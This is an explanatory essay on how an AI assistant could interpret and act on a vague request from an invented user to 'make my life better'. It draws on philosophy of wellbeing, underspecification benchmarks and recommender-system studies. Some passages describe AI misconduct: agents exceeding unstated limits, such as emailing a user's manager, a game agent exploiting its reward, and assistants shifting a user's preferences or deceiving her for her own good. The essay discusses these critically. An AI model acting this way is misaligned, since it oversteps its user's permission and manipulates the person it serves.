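# How an AI assistant should respond to open-ended requests to improve someone's life

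## The request and what it leaves open

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and can increasingly carry out tasks such as moving a meeting or sending an email. Most requests have a clear goal, such as a translated letter or a working spreadsheet. But some people ask for help with their life as a whole without saying what would count as success. They leave the assistant to judge what a better life would be for them and how far it may go in bringing one about. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries over what makes a life go well, and medical ethicists have debated for decades what one person may do for another's good.

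Maya, an invented user, writes to her assistant: "I feel stuck. Make my life better. You can see my calendar, email and screen-time report." Last month she told it that she wanted a promotion by spring. Her calendar shows that she works late four evenings a week and cancelled three dinners with friends this month. Her screen-time report shows that she watches videos past midnight.

Her message is an extreme form of an ordinary request. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of sampled conversations with its assistant, Claude, people ask what they should do in their personal lives.

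### Missing information and double meanings

Maya's request is under-specified rather than ambiguous, since "better" has only one meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes the two, reserving "ambiguity" for words and sentences with several meanings, such as "bat". A speaker with three sisters who says "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is clear but leaves out which sister. "Aunt" likewise has one sense that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. An order of filet mignon does not specify cooked or raw, but the setting fills this in, so a diner expects it cooked and a butcher's customer expects it raw.

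Maya's "better" has one meaning that fits many different changes, just as "aunt" has one meaning that fits both a mother's sister and a father's sister. If she had sent the same words to a career coach or a sleep clinic, the setting would have supplied much of the missing detail, but a general-purpose assistant brings no such setting. The phrase in her message that comes closest to having two meanings is "You can see", which could state a technical fact or give permission. Under either reading, she hasn't said that the assistant may change anything.

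AI researchers make the same distinction more formally. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether language models ask for the information they lack, treats a request as a set of variables, some constraints on them, and a target to solve for. It calls a request ambiguous when its words yield several different such problems, and underspecified when they yield one problem with a value missing. In its example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. The puzzle is easy to understand, but nobody can work out how many eggs remain without the starting number.

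Missing values are also harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas missing information leaves no trace, so a model can silently assume a value and answer confidently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long office-style tasks, observes that users may not know which details matter either. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classified how AI research agents responded to underspecified queries and found that every agent most often answered without acknowledging any gap. Stating an assumption was less common. The paper suggests that the unacknowledged gaps may have been minor enough to fill by guessing, but the gap in Maya's request is not minor.

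Maya's case also doesn't fully fit the technical definition. Janet had some definite number of eggs, and Huang and colleagues likewise confine underspecification to missing facts about the case, with the user's intent already clear. Maya's message does lack facts of that kind, such as whether anyone requires her to work late. But it also lacks an aim, and she may have no settled aim to report. Here, "underspecified request" therefore means a request that leaves out information needed to carry it out well, whether that is the goal, the limits or the person's circumstances. Janet could answer a question about the eggs with a number she already knows, but Maya may only start deciding what she wants once she is asked.

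### The goal, the means and how much she hands over

The message leaves out three things, and one is Maya's goal. She could want the promotion, more sleep, time with her friends, or simply to stop feeling stuck. The wish she stated a month ago does not explain today's message. She may feel stuck because the promotion has not come, or because pursuing it has taken up her evenings, and her calendar fits either explanation.

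Even if the assistant knew that she wanted the promotion above all, it would still not know how she should pursue it. She could work more hours, spend the same hours on work her manager notices, ask the manager what stands in the way, or apply to another firm. Choosing among these requires knowledge of her workplace that isn't in her calendar.

The request also leaves open how much Maya wants to delegate, that is, which decisions she wants the assistant to make or carry out for her. She may want a few suggestions to think over, or drafts that she can send or delete. Or she may want the assistant to rebook the dinners, decline the evening meetings and lock the video app at eleven without asking her first. "Make my life better" is phrased as an order to act, but the only access she mentions is permission to look.

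*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for AI agents doing computer work. The study took 48 tasks and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (which actions the agent may take and which need approval). It ran five models under four control programs, 20,160 runs in all, and compared each result with the fully specified version of the same task. Goal gaps cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment gave them no reply. Context gaps mainly led agents to read and write far more text, with no gain in success. Constraint gaps cut the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the rules fell by 73.0 points.

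The large drop in that last figure is partly a result of the scoring, because the evaluators scored every run against the full rules, including rules the agent had never seen. The tasks, such as setting directory permissions, were also very different from helping with someone's friendships, and "context" is narrower than the choice of means that Maya faces. Still, the same asymmetry applies to her request. An agent that does not know the goal tends to stall, which the person notices, but one that does not know the limits finishes the task anyway. If Maya never said whether the assistant may email her manager, nothing about the task of getting her promoted would stop it from doing so.

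### Six things the assistant could aim at

The assistant needs an aim to guide how it fills these gaps. The best-known survey of the options is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. The paper separates the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue a given aim from the normative problem of choosing the aim. It lists six candidate aims, mainly with one person and one artificial agent in mind. Applied to Maya, these aims would lead to quite different evenings.

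| Target | What the assistant follows | What it would do for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | Make any change that counts as an improvement, however trivial or unwelcome |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the words | Treat the feeling of being stuck as the problem, and last month's promotion remark as a clue to it |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Keep the evenings clear for work, stop proposing dinners, line up the next video |
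| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Find out whether late work helps her chances, and follow the choice she would make knowing the answer |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Protect her sleep and her friendships, even at some cost to the promotion |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Help her within limits, counting what it owes to her friends and colleagues as well |

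Gabriel quickly sets literal instructions aside because following them exactly can produce results nobody wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Maya's request has the opposite problem. It is so broad that following it literally rules out almost nothing, so the assistant cannot treat literal obedience as a neutral option, and someone still has to decide what improving her life would involve.

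The natural fix is to infer what Maya intends, but Gabriel thinks this is demanding because it takes a grasp of language, culture and everything people leave unsaid. He also warns that an intention can rest on bad information or poor reasoning. His paper touches on the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that intentions are usually parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. Maya may not have filled in her plan yet, so even an assistant that understood her intentions perfectly might find only that she wants something to change.

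Maya's behaviour gives the assistant firmer evidence, and the assistant doesn't have to ask her anything more. This is the appeal of revealed preferences, which are inferred from what someone does rather than what they say. Gabriel's main objection is that people often choose what harms them. Informed preferences are meant to exclude such mistakes. If Maya stays late to get promoted, but her firm promotes people for winning clients and nobody there notices who stays late, she is making a mistake, and would presumably go home if she were better informed. But the assistant has to judge for itself what she would want with better information, and correcting her mistakes may not remove every harmful preference. Gabriel cites David Hume's point that someone can have full information and reason soundly about means, yet still want anything at all, including their own harm.

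Aiming directly at wellbeing avoids that problem, because the assistant no longer has to rely on what Maya wants. Gabriel is fairly optimistic about this approach. He argues that people disagree about what wellbeing is, but most accept a core that includes health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. His objection is that an action can be in a person's interest even if they aren't entitled to take it. For example, taking credit for a colleague's project might win Maya her promotion.

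Gabriel favours values as the target, mainly because principles can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. This gives individuals wide choice within a fixed limit, and an assistant could follow similar rules. This leaves open which principles to use and who picks them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. The advantage is that an assistant can ask about these criteria. It could ask Maya to recall a decision she made for the right reasons, and what she was paying attention to when she made it. She could answer this more easily than "what are your values?", but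 the assistant would learn nothing from her answer about what her friends are owed.

The assistant supplies more of the judgement, and Maya less, with each step from instructions down to wellbeing. Four years later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) concluded that developers should not rely on users' preferences or intentions alone, because these can differ from what is good for the user. They also recognised that parts of what is good for someone may conflict, such as their wishes and their long-term health. They expected guidance on such conflicts to come from users and from principles that society adopts for the particular use of the assistant. Both kinds of guidance require some idea of what a good life contains.

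### What "better" could mean

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* narrows the philosophical use to what is good for someone in itself, rather than as a means to something else. By this definition, a job title probably wouldn't be part of Maya's wellbeing, though it could plausibly lead to several things that are. Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

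**Pleasure.** Hedonism is the view that the best life for a person has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. Derek Parfit thought that pleasures share no single sensation, since quenching a thirst feels so little like reading a tragedy. He suggested that pleasures are instead experiences people want while having them. On that version, Maya's screen-time report is poor evidence of pleasure, because it shows that a video played for an hour after midnight but not whether she wanted the experience as it went on.

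Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. A crude hedonist assistant could produce a small-scale version by convincing Maya that her friends do not mind and the promotion is coming. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue friendship or work for its own sake, so the intuition against the machine may be useful but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as a stand-off and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism after only a brief discussion of the thought experiment.

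**Satisfied desire.** On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Parfit uses two examples to show how much revision this idea needs. Suppose you meet a stranger with a serious illness, strongly hope they are cured, and never hear of them again. If they are cured, your desire is satisfied, but your life is no better for it. Parfit therefore limits the theory to desires about one's own life. He then imagines an injection that makes you wake each morning with a powerful desire for another dose, which is free, always available, and neither pleasant nor painful. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, each weighted by strength, the addiction increases your wellbeing. With invented numbers, if each morning's satisfied craving counts for 5 and the standing wish not to be an addict counts for minus 50, the total turns positive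 on the eleventh morning and keeps rising.

Parfit finds this absurd, and concludes that the desires that matter are global ones, about one's life or some part of it taken as a whole. You have already taken the cravings into account in preferring not to be an addict. The distinction between local and global desires is especially useful for someone like Maya. Wanting one more video at half past twelve is a local desire. When she says "I feel stuck," she is close to judging a whole stretch of her life. Her desire for the promotion could be either local or global, depending on whether it reflects the career she wants or is only a desire for the next step.

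Global desires can rest on ignorance, so many desire theorists add that the person must know the relevant facts. John Rawls's grass-counter remains an objection even after all these repairs. He imagines a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about the alternatives, who wants above all to spend life counting blades of grass. The refined theory implies that this would be the best life for this person. Some philosophers accept that result. Others take it as a sign that the theory has things backwards, since people want to write a novel because they think it is worth doing, rather than the other way around.

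**A list of objective goods.** Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty, so by his list an assistant that deceived Maya for her own good would be harming her.

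The usual complaint is that such lists are élitist, because something could count towards your wellbeing "even if it left you utterly cold and uninterested" (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). One answer is a hybrid theory, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. Parfit closes with a view of this sort. Pleasure in worthless things may have no value, and neither may knowledge or love without any pleasure, but taking pleasure in knowledge or love may be worth a great deal, because the value of a whole need not equal the sum of its parts. A list can also include autonomy, which is a person's authority over their own decisions and the ability to exercise it. Accepting a theory of wellbeing does not by itself commit anyone to interfering in other people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could hold a highly élitist view of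 the good life and still oppose every kind of paternalism.

These theories agree about much of Maya's week, so an assistant can do her some good without deciding which one is right. If she enjoys her friends' company and wants more of it, a hedonist, a desire theorist and a list theorist would all want to save the dinners. All three would also want her to sleep more, since sleep helps with nearly everything else. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should promote flourishing as well as prevent harm, describes this kind of overlap as a chain in which virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness.

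The theories give different advice when what someone enjoys, what she wants and what is worthwhile differ. Suppose Maya finds the dinners tiring and feels relief each time she cancels. A hedonist would let them go, unless later loneliness outweighs the relief. A desire theorist would ask whether, looking at her life as a whole, she wants to be someone who keeps her friends. A list theorist would count the fading friendships as a loss whether or not she cares about them, or, on the hybrid view, only if some part of her still does. A hedonist would judge the promotion by how the months before and after it feel. A desire theorist would give it weight because she wants it, provided she would still want it once she understood the job clearly. A list theorist would give little weight to the new title and more to any skill she gains on the way.

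Desire and list theories also differ over what should change an assistant's mind. Parfit observes that the two could agree in every verdict and remain distinct, because a desire theory says deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while a list theory says they do not want it because it is bad for them. If Maya wrote back, "I don't care about those friends any more", a desire theorist would treat that as close to decisive, while a list theorist would wonder what had made her stop caring.

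### The default that training supplies

No assistant on the market works through these theories before it replies. Its first answer to Maya depends heavily on preference-based training, which pushes a model towards the responses that raters or users prefer when shown alternatives. In a common version, the model writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks one. From many such choices, developers fit a second model that gives each reply a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

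$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as reply A's score rises above the other's. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies. The judge can also be an AI. For its recent models, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented relationship problems, then had a separate copy of Claude grade them against a written statement of how Claude should behave.

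Of Gabriel's targets, training on raters' choices is closest to revealed preferences, though the preferences may not be Maya's. A rater compares two pieces of text, usually within minutes and often on behalf of a stranger. The resulting score can reflect that a reply to Maya seems warm, sensible and well organised, but not whether she was sleeping better by spring. Grading against written principles moves the method towards Gabriel's sixth target and again raises his question of who chooses the principles. The grader still sees only the conversation, so the grade can't reflect whether her sleep improved either.

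## Working out what someone wants from what they do

Maya's assistant could try to work out what she wants from her calendar and screen-time report, without asking her. Recommender systems already work in much this way. They choose which videos, posts or articles billions of people see next, mainly by predicting what each person will click, watch or share. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for two minutes. Recommender systems are a long-running test of whether behaviour shows what people want. Such a system would treat Maya's midnight videos as a reason to show her more of them.

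### A user in two minds

Many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform designed only to benefit its users, and finds that it can still make them worse off because it measures only how much they consume. The harm in this model therefore doesn't depend on the usual explanation, which is that platforms earn more when people stay longer. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach, in which case a host who kindly refills it makes the guest's evening worse.

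The model divides the user into an impulsive part, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective part, which looks ahead and has other uses for the time. A session then runs item by item:

- While the reflective part still wants to watch, it gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item. Each item also costs it $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing and still cost $W$.
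- With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive part, and the next item starts whatever the reflective part wants. Otherwise the reflective part decides, and leaves if it has had enough.

The paper calls $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. On average the user watches $1/(1-q)$ items that the reflective part wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ items that it doesn't. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected value to the reflective part, $S$, are therefore

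$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective part also decides whether to open the app. If $E[S]$ is negative, the user doesn't open it, and both figures are zero.

Some invented numbers show how the two diverge. Suppose each wanted item is worth 2, the alternative use of the time is worth 1, and $q$ is 0.9. The platform then changes only the moreishness of what it shows.

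| Moreishness $p$ | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that keeps whichever change lengthens sessions will move steadily down this table. Each step looks like an improvement until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the longest session the platform can achieve is worth nothing to the user.

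Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform leaves $p$ at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, raising $q$ from 0.9 to about 0.93, the user again watches 14 items but now gets a value of 14 from them. The platform's log records 14 items in both cases. Moreishness isn't always harmful, either. Suppose that more gripping videos are also somewhat better, so that an item's value rises from 2 towards 2.4 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1. The session is then worth 11 at $p = 0.5$, slightly more than with no pull, but 9.2 at $p = 0.8$. The paper compares some content to chips and some to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

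Anyone who has only a person's behaviour to go on faces the same difficulty. The paper gives the example of a browser plugin meant to help users by reordering their feeds. The plugin earns nothing from advertising, but without more information it too can only favour whatever the user engages with most. An assistant that has only Maya's screen-time report is in the same position.

The model also treats the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones and the impulsive part as an obstacle to them. That is an assumption about what is good for people, and a hedonist might object that the pleasure of eating the chips matters too.

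### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers can check the model's central claim by asking users about the content an algorithm chose for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. It hid the page while it did this so that nobody saw the tweets early. Participants then viewed both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

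Twitter selects tweets by predicting engagement, and its own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. But people said they wanted Twitter's selection only slightly more than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they wanted it less (by 0.18). Twitter's selection also contained much more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers somewhat angrier (0.27), though also slightly happier (0.12).

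The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each feed at only one moment. The newest tweets were also not a neutral baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a similar result from a later test on Bluesky, where an engagement-based feed amplified moral and emotional posts, and posts favouring the reader's own group, around the 2024 US election.

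Milli and her co-authors measured how well an existing algorithm matched people's wishes. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023) built an algorithm to serve those wishes directly. They first showed 898 people 52 posts linking to news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then used these answers to train models that predicted both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other posts, such as whether the person would read an article now or save it for later.

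In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts. The system then recommended each person one of ten further articles, picked to match their predicted actual preference, to match their predicted ideal preference, or at random. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions pointed to different articles.

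| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

An algorithm judged by clicks would have picked the wrong version, according to its own users. But people enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less, so the experiment also shows a drawback of giving people what they wish they wanted. The gains are also less certain than they look. The ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks people ought to read about finance may report feeling better off after doing so, whether or not they save any money. The experiment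 ended after one article, too early to measure any savings.

In the main experiment, the system inferred new participants' ideals from their behaviour without asking about them. It could do this because 898 other people had already answered the question about their own ideals. Behaviour can therefore indicate what people wish they wanted, but only after someone has asked enough people to learn how to interpret it.

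### Regret, self-control and cutting down

If Maya's impulsive side leads her to watch videos at midnight, we would expect her to regret watching them and to be better off watching fewer. Recent research supports the prediction about regret more than the one about being better off.

The length of a social media session is a weak guide to whether someone regrets it. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) compared how long people used social media with how long they had meant to. The gap between the two predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36), and once the analysis included the gap, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. Some participants said they knew they were overrunning and couldn't stop, while others noticed only afterwards how much time had passed. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), a study of 34,000 phone screenshots, found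 the most regret when people picked up the phone with no specific goal, and less when they were messaging someone or looking something up. People who had meant to communicate drifted into browsing social media more than 60% of the time.

In the model, these studies measure $p/(1-p)$, the number of items watched after the user has had enough. A screen-time report contains only the total time. Ninety minutes of video could be an hour more than Maya intended or what she had planned.

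Self-control problems still seem to account for a good deal of social media use, though not most of it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about a third of use to these problems. In their field experiment, paying people to use social media less led to cuts that lasted after the payments stopped, and an app for setting one's own time limits also reduced use substantially.

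Trials that measure wellbeing have found that leaving social media has small effects or none. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report two large randomised experiments from before the 2020 US election. Some people left a platform for six weeks, while a comparison group left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

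Asking people to cut down did even less. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults in total. Researchers told some of them to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The instruction didn't improve their mental health, and the great majority of them went over the limit. Because so few complied, the experiments are better evidence about the effect of setting a limit than about the effect of keeping to it.

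People seem to respond better to a limit they choose. The app tested in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* shows a full-screen reminder after an interval the user sets, such as ten minutes on Instagram. In a randomised trial, the app cut social media use by about 29 minutes a day. In the model, the reminder lowers $p$ by giving the reflective part a chance to decide. However, the deactivation experiments suggest that even a large cut in time may do little for someone's mood.

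These trials weaken the obvious inference that Maya's videos are making her unhappy and that she should watch fewer. But none of them looked separately at use after midnight, which could do much more harm through lost sleep than scrolling does on average. An assistant could reasonably suspect that the videos harm her sleep, but it could not conclude from these averages that blocking them would help her feel less stuck.

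Behaviour can also mislead without any failure of self-control, because people respond to what others do. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, argues that many people use social media because other people use it, and would be better off if everyone used it less. He reports that people would pay far less to use the platforms than they would demand to give them up. These users are acting sensibly given what everyone else does, but would prefer a different situation. Maya's late evenings at the office could be similar. If all her colleagues stay until eight, she may be staying because they do, and her calendar is weak evidence of the hours she would choose if they went home at six.

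### Why surveys and ideals are imperfect corrections

If people's behaviour is a misleading guide to what they want, a platform can ask them, as some already do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Meta reduces the answers to two categories and uses them to train a small additional model that predicts how everyone else would answer. The question covers only interest in the video, so Maya could truthfully give a cooking video a 5 at twenty to one in the morning while wishing she were asleep.

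People's overall judgments of their own use are also hard to interpret. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) studied people who said Facebook was harming their lives and that they had trouble controlling their use. They spent 21.6% more time on the site than other users, and more of their sessions were late at night, but they also rated that time as 9.1% more valuable. Perhaps they did get more out of it, or perhaps people justify to themselves what they can't stop doing. If the survey had measured only value, these users would have seemed more satisfied than the others.

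Following stated wishes can also cause problems. Milli and her co-authors took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and rebuilt the feed from the ten that person most wanted. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform choosing from millions of tweets instead of twenty might find civil ones from the other side. Still, these readers heard less from people they disagreed with, and nothing in their answers suggested that they minded.

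A platform can't simply aim to minimise regret either. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that a person who never opens the app has no regrets about it, even if some of the videos would have been worth watching. Their model supports using surveys to interpret behaviour. A platform could ask people how much they valued each session and compare the answers with session length. If value rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both good and hard to stop watching. The platform could also insert a pause. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who were only watching on impulse will tend to leave. It is another warning sign if people visit less often but stay longer. None of these checks requires anybody to state an ideal, but each depends on a theory of why people behave as they do, which can't be derived from the raw data alone.

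### Preferences that the system can change

So far, this section has treated the user's preferences as hidden but fixed. A system that interacts with someone every day can also satisfy them by changing what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets this problem out formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. Usually a single reward function $R$ scores every step. The paper instead allows a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's current preferences, and lets the system's actions change $\theta$. The same step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$ can then receive two different scores:

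$$R_{\theta}(s, a, s') \neq R_{\theta'}(s, a, s')$$

Suppose an assistant plans one free evening a week for Maya over ten weeks. A dinner with friends is currently worth 5 to her, and an evening of videos is worth 2. If she spends the first evening on videos, her tastes shift, and from then on a dinner is worth 1 to her and videos are worth 6. This example uses invented numbers and an unrealistically fast shift to show the difficulty.

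| Whose preferences count | Ten dinners | Ten evenings of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Maya's on each evening | 50 | 56 |
| Maya's at the end of the plan | 50 | 60 |

An assistant that tries to keep Maya as satisfied as possible each evening will choose the videos, because they make her easier to satisfy. She would resemble Parfit's imagined addict, who adds to the sum of satisfied desires by satisfying a craving every day. Asking Maya at the end would not expose the problem, since she would sincerely say she was content.

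Judging plans by her original preferences avoids this result, but it also counts against changes she might later be glad of. If she has never cared for music but would come to enjoy a friend's choir, a plan scored only by her present tastes would never include it. A stricter rule would allow a plan only if it scored higher under both her old and her new preferences. Neither plan passes, because dinners score higher under the old preferences (50 to 20) and videos under the new ones (60 to 10). The paper compares eight natural ways of defining success and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing training methods can reward questionable influence without anyone intending it.

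Some evidence suggests that feeds change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the influence may depend on the platform or on the direction of the switch. The experiment measured political opinions rather than tastes in videos or friends. But if a feed can change opinions in seven weeks, a survey taken at the end will partly reflect the feed's influence.

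### How well relatives predict

Feeds rely on taps and pauses, so their mistakes might only show that these are thin evidence of what someone wants. Someone who had known Maya for thirty years should guess better. Medical researchers have tested a version of this idea, because doctors often need a decision about a patient who is unconscious or too ill to make one. In most US states they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, whose task is to choose what the patient would have chosen.

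*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. The studies asked people who could still answer for themselves whether they would want a particular treatment in a hypothetical situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answer. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. Pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better either, and several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

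A year later, the same researchers compared relatives' predictions with a rule that used no knowledge of the individual patient (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). They drew the rule from surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Both scores exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

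The rule and the relatives score equally but make different kinds of error. The rule is wrong about everyone who disagrees with the majority, including members of religious groups who would want treatment even in a permanent coma. A relative might know that the patient is one of them. But relatives tend to expect the patient to decide much as they would themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, observed this in 153 people predicting their romantic partners' decisions.

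*I Wish I Knew*, a more recent study of older couples, summarises research in which talking about end-of-life wishes did little to make surrogates more accurate, but did make them less likely to say that they didn't know. Similarly, an assistant that has read three years of Maya's email might stop treating her preferences as uncertain without getting any better at predicting them.

The comparison with medicine is limited because few people have ever faced a decision about a ventilator, so the patients may have had no settled answer for their relatives to predict. Maya decides about dinners and late meetings every week, and her assistant can see how she decides. Even so, the result for the population rule suggests that any personalised assistant should have to predict its user's choices more accurately than it could from their age and kind of job alone. If Maya's assistant can't, her history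 is adding detail to its answers without making them more accurate.

### Maya's midnight videos

An assistant with memory has many of the same problems. Maya's screen-time report, like a platform's log, records how long she watched but not how long she meant to. If the assistant also acts on what it infers, by arranging her evenings or choosing what to remind her about, it can shape the habits it later reads as her preferences.

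The assistant is better placed than a feed because it can ask Maya what she wants and can combine records that a video app doesn't have, such as her late meetings, the cancelled dinners and her remark about the promotion. Most feeds ask people almost nothing, though this may be changing. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an AI interviewer that asks people what a feed is for before building it. The assistant's position differs even more from that of a surrogate, who has to predict what a patient wants because the patient can't answer. Maya can answer, so unless she has asked the assistant to decide for her, it has much less excuse for relying on a prediction about something important.

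Even combined records can fit more than one explanation. Suppose the assistant finds that Maya watches videos past midnight only on the four nights a week when she works late. Work may exhaust her so that she can't stop the next video from starting. Or she may get home at nine and have only the hours around midnight when nobody wants anything from her. Both explanations fit the pattern equally well, but in the second she is deliberately choosing to watch.

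With the earlier numbers and a moreishness of 0.8, a session is worth 6 to Maya in the early evening. Near midnight the alternative is sleep, so suppose $W$ rises from 1 to 1.5. The session is then worth −1, and the model predicts that she won't open the app, but she does watch. She may have opened it at eleven and lost track of time, or a friend may have sent her a link, which the paper treats as a way of starting a session that bypasses the reflective part. Or the numbers may be wrong, and an hour to herself may be worth much more to her than 2 per video. The mismatch shows that the model of Maya is missing something, but doesn't identify what it is.

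Asking her how long she meant to stay when she opened the app last night would help more than another month of data. If she meant to stay twenty minutes and stayed ninety, most of that time is poor evidence of what she wants, and she might welcome a reminder that she sets for twenty minutes. If she meant to stay until one, blocking the app would take away the only part of the day she has to herself, and the assistant would do better to talk to her about the four late evenings.

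## When help becomes paternalism

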